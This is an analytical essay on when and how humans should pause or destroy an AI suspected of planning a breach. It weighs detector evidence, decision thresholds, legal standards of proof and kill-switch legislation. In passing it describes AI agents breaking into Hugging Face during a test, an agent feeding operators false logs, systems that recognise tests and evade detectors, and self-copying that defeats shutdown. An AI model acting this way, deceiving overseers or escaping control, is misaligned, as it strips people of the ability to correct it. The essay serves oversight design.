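| Repeats 90% of the first one's false alarms and 95% of its correct ones | 76 | 899 | 8% |

If the two detectors have largely the same flaws, the second alarm raises the probability of guilt from 7.4 percent to only about 8 percent. The agencies had the same problem with Curveball, whose claims reached them in almost 100 reports. Two language models that read the same transcript are likely to make the same mistakes, especially if one company trained both. An alarm from a language model and a chip count based on the cloud company's electricity meter would be more independent, because they are very unlikely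 to be wrong for the same reason.

The answer also depends on what share of AI systems are planning a breach, which nobody knows. If the share is 1 in 100, a system that sets off a single alarm has a 45 percent chance of being guilty. If it is 1 in 10,000, the chance is less than 1 percent. People who disagree about whether AIs tend to be dangerous can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same alarm, and a better argument about the alarm won't settle their disagreement.

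Deliberate evasion makes an alarm weaker evidence of guilt. If guilty systems learn to avoid the detector and it catches only 20 percent of them, a single alarm means about a 2 percent chance of guilt, because innocent systems still set it off as often as before. Frequent checks also weaken the evidence from a single alarm. If the detector checks an innocent system every day and each check has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the system has a 63 percent chance of raising at least one within 100 days. When a system fails a check, investigators therefore also need to know how many it has passed.

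### What investigators could not do in Iraq

People with access to a suspected AI can put copies of it through the same situation many times. American agencies had no comparable way to study Saddam Hussein before the Iraq war, because they could not question him or watch him in a situation they chose. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to rud.is, the models acted against real targets on the internet in ten of the runs. A single run picked at random would have had about a 92 percent chance of showing no such action.

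The AI Security Institute's results also suggest that intent is less clear-cut for an AI than for a dictator. Models did not always behave the same way, even when given an identical task. In a test that OpenAI designed after the breach, a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and software. The question of whether such a system intends to break the agreement may therefore have no single answer. Investigators can instead ask how often copies of it take steps toward a violation, and under what conditions.

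Repeated tests are much less useful if the system recognizes them. Suppose one alarm has put the chance of guilt at 7.4 percent, and a guilty system misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognize. If it never recognizes a test, ten clean results lower the chance of guilt to less than 0.01 percent. But if there is a 60 percent chance that a guilty system would recognize all of the tests, ten clean results lower it only to about 4.6 percent, and a thousand more would hardly change it. Investigators would learn more from one test that is very hard to distinguish from a real opportunity to misbehave than from repeating the same obvious test.

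Precautions can also limit what investigators can learn. OpenAI restricted access to the research model after the breach, so Wijk and colleagues could read what its agents had written but could not ask it new questions. They also had to ask OpenAI for more data. Their first roughly 285 transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity, and their account changed substantially when they received more than 1,000 others. Unlike Iraq under inspection, OpenAI could hand over nearly the whole record, but Wijk and colleagues still depended on its willingness to do so.

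A protective AI might be the only investigator fast enough to read such a record, but it may have the same blind spots as the suspect. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because people could not have read all the material in time. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents seem more innocent than they were. They found no case in which it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have caught one. Hugging Face avoided some of this risk by using another developer's model, though it chose that model only because the safety filters on the others interfered with the work.

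## How much evidence each kind of action needs

After a single alarm from a good detector, the chance that the flagged system is planning a breach can be 7.4 percent. Whether that is enough evidence depends on what humans would do in response, which simple decision theory can help work out. Let p be the probability that the system will commit a catastrophic breach if nobody acts, and let L be the harm the breach would do. A strike would prevent the breach with probability s. Striking an innocent system does harm F to the system and its users. A strike also does harm c to bystanders, whether the system is guilty or innocent.

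The expected benefit of striking is p·s·L, and the expected harm is (1 − p)·F + c. Humans should therefore strike when:

p·s·L > (1 − p)·F + c

Moving every term with p to the left gives p(s·L + F) > F + c, so the evidence threshold is:

p* = (F + c) / (s·L + F)

The table applies this to four cases, with L set at 1,000. The numbers are invented, and their units are arbitrary because only the ratios affect the result.

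| Action | s | F | c | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause with the weights preserved | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| The same pause when a hospital relies on the system | 0.9 | 1 | 100 | 11% |
| Destruction of every known copy | 0.9 | 200 | 100 | 27% |
| Destruction when other copies may be hidden | 0.3 | 200 | 100 | 60% |

At a probability of 7.4 percent, an ordinary pause has an expected benefit of about 67 and an expected harm of about 1. Destroying the system has the same expected benefit, but its expected harm is about 285. The alarm therefore justifies an ordinary pause but not destroying the system. It also doesn't justify pausing the system the hospital relies on, at least until the hospital has a backup.

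Also, not every planned breach would be catastrophic. If only one in ten would be, p falls from 7.4 percent to 0.74 percent, which is still enough to justify the ordinary pause.

American judges weigh similar considerations when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that binds one side of a dispute before the trial. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner (1986) wrote that the judge should try to minimize the harm from a mistaken decision. The judge should grant the order only if P × Hp exceeds (1 − P) × Hd, where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. This is the threshold formula with s equal to 1 and c equal to 0, except that Posner would also add any harm to third parties to one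 side or the other. He warned that judges usually cannot put numbers on these factors, and offered the formula only as an aid to thinking.

The staplers case also suggests a way to lower F. The company that asked for the order had to post a $5 million bond, from which the other company could claim damages if the order was wrong. Humans who pause a capped AI could post a similar bond, perhaps in computing time. An innocent system would then lose less from the pause and have less reason to resist it.

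### If humans could pause the system instead

The threshold of 27 percent comes from comparing destruction with doing nothing, but humans who can reach a system well enough to destroy it can often pause it. If the pause would work just as well, destruction is never the better choice, however strong the evidence. If the pause has only a 50 percent chance of preventing the breach and destruction has a 90 percent chance, destruction adds an expected benefit of 400p and an expected harm of 199(1 − p) + 100. The threshold for choosing destruction over the pause is therefore 299/599, or about 50 percent.

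Setting s at 0.9 is optimistic for a pause, because it assumes that humans will use the time well. If they have only a 10 percent chance of finding the plan or removing the means before the pause ends, s is 0.1 and the threshold rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. F also grows as the pause goes on. If each week does 1 unit of harm to an innocent system and s stays at 0.1, a suspicion of 7.4 percent supports a pause of about eight weeks. Humans would need new evidence to extend it further.

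Humans who applied the lowest threshold mechanically could also pause nearly any AI on the slightest pretext. The 7.4 percent figure is based on the assumption that 1 system in 1,000 is planning a breach, so every system starts with a 0.1 percent probability of planning one, before anyone has looked at it. Humans therefore need a further rule that ties a pause to facts about the particular system.

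### The one percent doctrine

If the harm from a breach, L, has no limit, the formula can justify almost any action, however harsh, because p* falls toward zero for every action as L grows. Raising L from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the threshold for destruction from 27 percent to 0.3 percent.

Dick Cheney, then the US vice president, reportedly reasoned in a similar way in November 2001, after officials told him that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden shortly before the September 11 attacks. In *Doctrinal Errors*, an interview in The American Prospect, the journalist Ron Suskind says Cheney responded that if there was a one percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of ...". Suskind named this the one percent doctrine. He argues that it guided American policy for years and made "mere suspicion"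 the standard for using the country's power.

Part of this reasoning is sound. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, an essay on precaution, accepts that even a low risk may justify regulation and that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster. The formula gives a threshold of 1 percent for destroying a system if L is about 33,000, which is 110 times the total harm from a mistaken strike. Someone who fears an AI takeover could defend that ratio.

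But Cheney's wording goes further than a 1 percent threshold. Treating a suspicion as a certainty sets p equal to 1, which eliminates the term (1 − p)·F. The harm of striking an innocent target then no longer counts, and the only remaining question is whether the strike would prevent more harm than it does to bystanders.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) that the doctrine leaves out the possible downsides of the response. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, reviewing the book in the *London Review of Books*, gives the invasion of Iraq as an example. It was meant to prevent a possible catastrophe, but it led to a great many deaths and a civil war, and it tied down the forces that the United States would have needed to apply the doctrine elsewhere.

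The same objection sets a minimum for the threshold. Suppose a strike on an innocent AI has a 1 percent chance of setting off a catastrophe as large as the one it was meant to prevent, perhaps because other AIs conclude that they are next. F then includes 0.01 × L, so it grows with L. The threshold cannot fall below 0.01/(0.9 + 0.01), or about 1.1 percent, however large L becomes. If the chance is 10 percent, the minimum is also 10 percent. People who call the danger unlimited therefore still have to estimate how likely a mistaken strike is to cause a danger of the same size.

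Waldron also describes what happens when officials respond to every improbable threat. American agencies suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of landmarks inside digital pictures, and soldiers repeatedly filled Grand Central Station in New York during 2003. Waldron thinks the theory had almost no basis. An agency that treats every such suspicion as certain cannot rank them. If humans destroyed 100 AI systems that each had a 1 percent chance of planning a catastrophe, they could expect to prevent 900 units of harm and cause 29,800.

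### What humans gain by waiting

Even a suspicion above the threshold does not always justify acting at once, because humans may learn more while they wait. If they think a system has a 30 percent chance of being guilty, destroying it now has an expected benefit of 270 and an expected harm of 240, for a net gain of 30. They could instead spend a week on an investigation that exposes 80 percent of guilty systems and wrongly accuses 1 percent of innocent ones, and destroy the system only if the investigation finds it guilty. If a guilty system has a 5 percent chance of attacking during that week, investigating first has an expected net gain of about 180, six times that of destroying the system now.

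In this example, striking immediately is better only if a guilty system is more than 83 percent likely to attack within the week. This gives some support, independent of international law, to the old requirement that a threat be imminent. The support is weaker when the suspect is good at hiding. If the investigation would expose only 20 percent of guilty systems, the threshold falls to 33 percent. Pausing the suspect would usually be better than either striking immediately or investigating without a pause, since it preserves the evidence and makes an attack during the investigation less likely.

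A low threshold, once known, also gives systems that have done nothing wrong less assurance that compliance will keep them safe, because innocent systems are struck often. F should include this loss. If it raises F from 200 to 400, the threshold for destruction rises from 27 to 38 percent. The loss is the hardest part of F to measure because it depends on what every other AI infers from the strike.

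### Standards of proof

Courts already require stronger evidence for harsher actions. As the Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) explains, American police may pat down someone's clothing for a weapon on reasonable suspicion, but they need probable cause to make an arrest. Neither standard has an official percentage, but *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey that asked judges to express them as percentages.

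| Standard | Typical use | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief stop or a pat-down | 42% |
| Probable cause | An arrest or a search | 50% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | A verdict in most civil cases | 54% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Detention before trial, or ending a parent's rights | 73% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90% |

Judges disagreed widely, most of all about reasonable suspicion, where the standard deviation was more than 22 percentage points. Their average figures for probable cause and for a preponderance of the evidence were nearly the same, although courts have said that probable cause does not require a belief to be more likely true than false. Some judges doubt that percentages help. In 2004 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., overturned a finding of robbery because the only evidence was a witness who rated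 her certainty at seven or eight out of ten. A dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". The drafters of a human–AI agreement might still prefer numbers, because they would then at least discover disagreements about what each standard means before a crisis.

All of these figures are far above the 0.1 percent that the formula gives for a pause, partly because most crimes do much less harm than an AI catastrophe. Courts probably also want to restrain police who might otherwise stop anyone they liked. If judges were only applying the formula, with s equal to 1 and c equal to 0, a threshold of 42 percent would imply that a pat-down harms an innocent person about 70 percent as much as the crime it might prevent, which few people would accept.

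They do this partly by requiring officers to give reasons. To stop someone, an officer must have "specific and articulable facts", and a hunch is not enough. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which an officer stopped two people at an airport because they carried similar bags, stood apart in line and glanced at each other. They had cocaine, but the Supreme Court ruled that the officer lacked grounds for the stop.

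A similar requirement would give very low thresholds the rule they lack. The chip order is a specific fact about a particular system. A protective AI that reported only a 2 percent risk score, with no reasons that humans could check, would be offering a hunch. Evidence can also build up in stages. Courts say that reasonable suspicion can become probable cause when officers discover more facts, and investigators could likewise move from reading a system's payment records to pausing it as they find more evidence.

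Another drug case illustrates a moral weakness in the formula. The Supreme Court held that an officer who found cocaine in a car had probable cause to arrest all three people inside, because any of them could have possessed it. If investigators knew that exactly one of three AI systems was planning a catastrophic breach but couldn't tell which, each would have a 33 percent chance of being guilty, above the formula's 27 percent threshold. Humans who followed the formula would destroy all three, knowing that two were innocent. They could expect to prevent 900 units of harm and cause 700. No court could convict all three people in the car knowing only that one of them was guilty. Pausing all three systems would avoid the problem if the pause works, and would do only 2 units of harm in total to the innocent ones.

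### Preventive detention

Most standards of proof apply to something a person has already done. Preventive detention is closer to a first strike because it depends on a prediction of what a person will do. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets judges hold some defendants before trial because they are dangerous. Prosecutors had accused Anthony Salerno of running the Genovese crime family and planned to call witnesses who would link him to two murder conspiracies. A lower court had objected that criminal law holds people responsible for what they have done, not for what they may do later.

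The law has several safeguards that an agreement with AIs could copy. Prosecutors must show, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would reasonably protect other people. The defendant can have a lawyer, testify and question witnesses. A judge who orders detention must give written reasons, and the defendant can appeal immediately. Another law limits how long the detention can last. The Supreme Court relied partly on these limits when it classified the detention as regulation rather than punishment.

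The rule about conditions of release, like the comparison between destroying a system and pausing it, rules out a harsh measure where a milder one would do. For an AI, release on conditions might mean running without internet access. The right to answer the accusation may be even more useful, since the capped system could be the only party able to explain the payment.

However, the law applies only to people whom police have already arrested for serious crimes, so it offers little support for a long detention of a capped system that has broken nothing. The Supreme Court did list exceptions in which governments may detain people without convicting them, including dangerous people with mental illness and enemy aliens in wartime. For a system that is only suspected, the police stop is probably the better model, since it is brief and gives officers time to find out more.

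### How the available tools change the threshold

The formula uses fixed values for s and c, but both depend on the tools humans have. If c is at least as large as s·L, the threshold reaches 100 percent or more, and even certainty that a system is guilty cannot justify the strike, because the only available weapon would do at least as much harm as it prevented.

A high-altitude nuclear pulse may fail this test. Vermeer notes that a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and estimates that it would take about 150 detonations to cover a tenth of the world's land. The attackers would have to space them out to let the atmosphere recover. The pulses might also wreck the power grid and computers that people would need to fight any part of the AI that survived. If s were 0.3, L were 1,000 and c were 400, s·L would be 300, which is less than c, so even proof of guilt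 would not be enough. Vermeer's scenario threatens humanity's survival, which would make L far larger than 1,000. But the detonations could also provoke a nuclear war, which might raise c just as much.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but the network has few central points to attack. Vermeer considers three methods:

- Twelve organizations run the root servers of the domain name system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all the servers went down, stored copies of their records would keep most addresses working for about a day.
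- The largest network companies could withdraw the routes that direct traffic between networks. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and nearly all of them would have to act at once.
- Workers could physically disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, so this would slow the traffic without stopping it.

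At best, these actions would contain the AI, and people would then have to organize its removal without the internet.

AI tools would probably have a lower c, because they would leave the power grid and the internet working. Besides the hunter/killer AI, Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that a rogue AI needs. Humans would want an off switch so that they could remove the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. Nobody has built either kind of tool for this purpose, so any value of s would be a guess. The value of c would also have to include the risk that the tool escapes control.

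Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread around the world. He recommends that governments plan and coordinate before a crisis, so that they can respond with many local actions instead of one global one. In the formula, such planning raises s and lowers c, so humans could act on weaker evidence without taking greater risks with innocent systems. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the second kind, s is zero, so no evidence could justify a strike. For these incidents, he recommends investing now in defenses that leave an AI less to attack.

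### Why cutting the power would be slow

Vermeer suggests that if humans know which building a system is in, they might cut its power instead of using a nuclear pulse. Cutting the power leaves the weights intact. But American officials have no lawful way to do it quickly, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026).

Colgan and colleagues rank six responses from mildest to most severe: monitoring the system, disconnecting it or revoking its credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the data center, forcing network companies to cut the data center off, and cutting the power. Any of the first five can fail. The system may hold credentials that nobody knows about, copies may be running on machines outside the developer's control, and the data center's operator may refuse to act or be impossible to reach. A capable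 AI could cause several of these failures at once by deceiving the people in charge.

In one example, a medium-sized company adapts an agent from another developer's model and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees. The company notices nothing because the agent gives it false logs. The developer of the original model has no control over the agent or the machines.

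If the companies involved would not act, officials would probably have to go to court. The agent might copy itself elsewhere before a judge ruled, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). Even a court order to disconnect the site from the grid might not stop the machines. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Data centers can also switch to backup power deliberately, as when the US Energy Department told East Coast sites to do so in July to leave more electricity for air conditioning (Hale, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, 2026).

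Delay raises the threshold because it lowers s, the chance that the action works. Suppose that cutting the power does 1 unit of harm to an innocent system and 20 to bystanders, and has a 90 percent chance of working if done at once. The threshold is then 2.3 percent. If the system has a 10 percent chance of copying itself elsewhere on each day of a two-week court case, s falls to about 0.2 and the threshold rises to 10 percent. A suspicion of 7.4 percent would justify cutting the power immediately but not after a two-week delay. Some systems might be able to move within minutes, and Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against those.

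It would be safer to start the quick, reversible measures earlier. Frightened officials may instead start the harshest measures earlier because those are slow. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for addressing who should decide to stop a system but neglecting how to stop it. A legal power to order a shutdown, such as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, raises s only if somebody can carry out the order in time.

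### A schedule of evidence

People cannot estimate five quantities carefully during an emergency, so humans and AIs would do better to agree on a schedule in advance. The schedule below combines the formula with the legal safeguards, and its percentages and time limits are only examples. It sets the threshold for destruction much higher than 27 percent because a pause is usually available and humans will seldom know whether s is closer to 0.9 or to 0.3.

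On this schedule, the chip order would let investigators read the capped system's payment records on the first day. Because some of the money seems to come from the system's account, they could also ask the cloud company to hold the delivery. If further evidence made it likely enough that the system itself had placed the order to prepare a catastrophic breach, they could pause the system but not delete it.

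| Action | Evidence | Longest duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | A specific fact, such as the chip order | 30 days | Investigators record their reasons, and auditors check them later |
| Throttling, or holding a delivery | A specific fact that links this system to a possible breach | 14 days | A second investigator checks within two days |
| Revoking credentials or computing power | The same, with at least a 1% chance of a catastrophic breach | 7 days | An independent reviewer checks within a day |
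| Pause with weights and memory preserved | The same, with at least a 5% chance, or more if other people depend on the system | 72 hours, with new evidence for each extension | An independent reviewer checks within a day, and the system may answer |
| Deletion of copies | Clear and convincing evidence, above 70%, that these copies are taking part and that a pause would fail | Permanent, so humans keep one complete copy offline | A hearing beforehand, with written reasons |
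| Destruction of hardware | The same, with an attack imminent or under way | Permanent | A hearing beforehand if time allows, or a full review afterwards, with compensation for the owners |
| Damage to shared infrastructure | Near certainty that a catastrophe has begun and that the damage would be smaller than the harm it prevents | The shortest time that would stop the attack | A decision under a plan that governments have agreed on in advance |

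## Who should authorize a strike

A schedule of evidence is of little use unless someone has the authority to decide when the evidence is good enough. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers want kill switches for AI but have not made clear who should use them, what they would shut off and when. The decision could fall to a president or minister acting alone, an agency with powers defined by law, a court, an international body or the protective AI itself. The table roughly compares these options.

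| Who decides | Time needed | Evidence available | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive alone | Hours | Whatever agencies and companies pass on | Low | Mostly afterwards, through courts and elections |
| Agency under a statute | Hours to days | Records it can demand from companies | Moderate, since politicians run it | The statute can require reasons, reports and appeals |
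| Court | Hours for a warrant, weeks for a contested case | Mainly what the applicant submits | High | Appeals and published rulings |
| International body | Days to months | What governments choose to share | No single government controls it, but some can block it | Weak |
| Protective AI | Seconds | Live logs, in more detail than people can read | Depends on who built it and what it wants | None, unless humans keep records and review them |

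### An order from the executive alone

In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models offline by sending the company a letter. Officials feared that people would misuse the models for cyberattacks. The case shows how an executive branch may behave when it can act within a day on disputed evidence. It offers no lessons about judging an AI's intentions, because nobody suspected the models of going rogue. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

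| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. A few trusted partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary that people could bypass the safeguards |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off everyone |
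| June 23 | A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court |
| June 26 | The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and access returned the next day |

The evidence was a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company later found in tests that at least eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA adds that Fable 5 had refused to review the researchers' code for security flaws, so they asked it to fix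 the code instead. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had been shown the research by Anthropic, concluded that the order harmed American cybersecurity.

Officials gave a very different account. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Axios' *They screwed us*, the administration had already threatened export controls after Anthropic let a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem and said it had ended the foreign organization's access without needing a threat. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release and that officials had given the company a 90-minute ultimatum.

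The way the dispute ended supports Anthropic's claim that the danger was modest, though Anthropic ran the comparison tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. It added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. According to DW, Commerce lifted the controls after the company agreed, among other things, to look for security problems proactively. Anthropic says government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they did, the old safeguards were a poor reason to withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of users.

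The legal basis was also weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the authority was at least plausible. Bloomberg then published the letter, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that Commerce had cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, although the order covered foreigners everywhere. Users who send a prompt never receive the model's weights or source code, so it is doubtful that they receive an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill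 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off every American user. The order also covered the company's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that this could have kept some researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government. An official who must rely on whatever law is available may do far more harm to bystanders than the danger requires, and that raises the amount of evidence needed to justify acting.

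The executive's independence was doubtful as well. The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies its computing power and competes with it. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and one official's complaint to Axios was mainly about the company's attitude. This doesn't prove bad faith, since officials may have believed Amazon and been too rushed to check. But the letter included no technical reasons that anyone could test, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had made a mistake or acted on a grudge.

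Speed would have been valuable if a rogue AI had been copying itself that Friday evening. But when a chip delivery is six months away, humans don't need to accept such weak safeguards in order to act quickly.

### An agency acting under a statute

The AI Kill Switch Act would move a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security and attach conditions to it. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran announced the bill on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). However, the printed text is dated July 13, a week before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible for the incident.

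Under the text in the U.S. House of Representatives, the secretary of homeland security would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". This requirement restricts first strikes much less than it appears to, because a covered incident need not have hurt anyone. The definition includes hiding an intention from a monitor and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million.

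An agent that cheats on a routine task arguably pursues an unintended goal, so an official who wanted to stop a capable model could probably find such an incident in its history. Under the concealment clause, officials would have to know that the capped system intended to break the agreement before they could establish that it hid that intention, and the bill sets no standard of proof. They could more easily show that it hid an action, such as paying for the chips.

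In other respects the bill may be too narrow. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A court might decide that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, but the drafters have not made this clear. The bill also applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, so it would not cover a medium-sized company that had lost control of an agent on rented machines, as in the Brown University white paper's example.

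The agency would have good access to evidence, since it could demand documents and testimony. But the evidence might arrive late, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face starting on July 11, so a report on August 4 would have been on time.

Most orders would be reversible, because the company would have to keep the model's weights. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company could therefore wait a week for its first answer, which would come from the official who had issued the order. Independent review would begin only at the federal appeals court in Washington, where the company would have 60 days to file. Disobeying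 the order could cost up to $20 million a day, so nearly every company would comply before challenging it.

The bill's design is reasonable for a short pause but poor for a long shutdown, because the order has no expiry date and the bill provides no compensation if the secretary was wrong. The secretary would have to audit whether the company had obeyed the order, but the bill would not require an audit of whether the order was justified. The secretary would have to explain the decision to Congress, which Commerce did not do in June.

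Lieu's new post as chair of the House Democratic caucus may help the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that he wanted Congress to pass shutdown powers before the session ended. None of the several competing proposals is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The Next Web reported in October on another, a draft that Anthropic had circulated privately and then promised to revise after safety advocates called it too weak.

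| Proposal | Who would decide | Main difference from the AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | New Commerce regulator | Creates a power to block models but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | New Commerce regulator | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |
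| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Requires the government to show an imminent catastrophic risk |

The SAFE AI Act is the most useful for a case like the chip order. Evaluators already working inside a company could ask about a suspicious payment the day they noticed it, and a limit on growth would reduce the need for strikes. However, most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic's draft comes closest to the Caroline standard. It offers the best protection against a repeat of June, but it would probably prevent the government from blocking a model whose preparations were well hidden.

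### Warrants for software on other people's machines

American courts have let the government act against dangerous software on other people's computers for more than a decade. The usual target is a botnet, a network of computers that criminals or spies have infected and control remotely. In 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the government take over the servers that ran a botnet called Coreflood and send the infected computers a command to stop the malware. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge issue a warrant for infected computers in many parts of the country, so agents do not have to apply in every district.

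The authority to strike can be very narrow. In early 2021 hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. In April a court in Houston let the FBI delete the web shells from hundreds of American computers without asking the owners first. Agents copied each web shell as evidence, deleted it and tried to notify the owner afterwards. They did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or remove any other malicious software. A judge could authorize a strike on a hidden AI copy in the same way, approving the method as well as the target.

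The closest precedent for a first strike is from March 2022, when the FBI, with a court's approval, removed malware called Cyclops Blink from the devices that controlled a botnet. American officials attributed the botnet to Russian military intelligence, and the attorney general said the government had disrupted the botnet before anyone could use it. But the judge did not have to predict an attack, because the hackers had already committed a crime by breaking into the devices.

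A judge could deal fairly easily with a capped system that had hidden copies of itself on stolen machines. It is much harder to see how a warrant could stop a system running on lawfully rented servers. Rule 41 covers property that a person intends to use in a crime, which might include the chips. But an AI is not generally a legal person, so prosecutors would probably need evidence about the intentions of a human helping it.

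Courts can act faster than the two-week delay in the earlier power-cut example suggests. A federal judge can issue a warrant by telephone, and a prosecutor with a prepared application might get one within hours. The process is fast because the judge hears only one side. That did little harm in the Exchange case because the web shells had no innocent use and experts could examine them in advance. An alert about an AI's intentions is far easier to get wrong, and a judge who saw only the protective AI's own summary would have little basis for doubting it.

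Botnets are also easier targets than a capable AI. The web shells stayed where they were while lawyers prepared the warrant application, but an AI might notice the investigation and move. An American warrant also gives the FBI no authority over a data center in another country.

### When the machines are in another country

If the host country agrees to a strike, its courts and agencies can authorize it. If the country refuses, anyone who wants to strike must either rely on self-defense, whose scope under Article 51 is disputed, or ask the UN Security Council. The Council can authorize force against a threat to the peace before anyone has attacked. Authorization needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Many of the world's most powerful AI systems are in the United States and China, where the Council would be least likely to authorize a strike because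 both countries hold vetoes. The Council can also be slow. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it began, August 2, 1990, but did not authorize force until November 29.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a way to make such decisions more reliable in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). They accept that preventive force can sometimes be justified, but only within institutions that hold states to account before and after they use it. A state that wants to strike would first present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial investigation afterwards. The state would have to help pay for the damage if the investigators found the strike unjustified, and countries that had opposed the strike would have to share the costs if the investigators found it justified. If the Council failed to act, the state could take its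 case to a coalition of democratic countries.

This scheme is appealing because it penalizes both kinds of error. The American and British governments would have known in early 2003 that investigators would search Iraq after the war and demand compensation if they found nothing. That might have made them more willing to allow a few more months of inspections. A government that blocked a necessary strike would also face a penalty, whereas a veto today carries none. The scheme's weakness is that nobody could easily make a powerful state pay.

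The investigators Buchanan and Keohane propose would have an unusual advantage if the strike only paused the AI, because they could examine its stored weights, memory and logs to learn whether it had been planning a breach. If the strikers had deleted everything, nobody could hold them to account in this way, so any agreement that relies on review after a strike should require the strikers to keep a complete copy of the AI.

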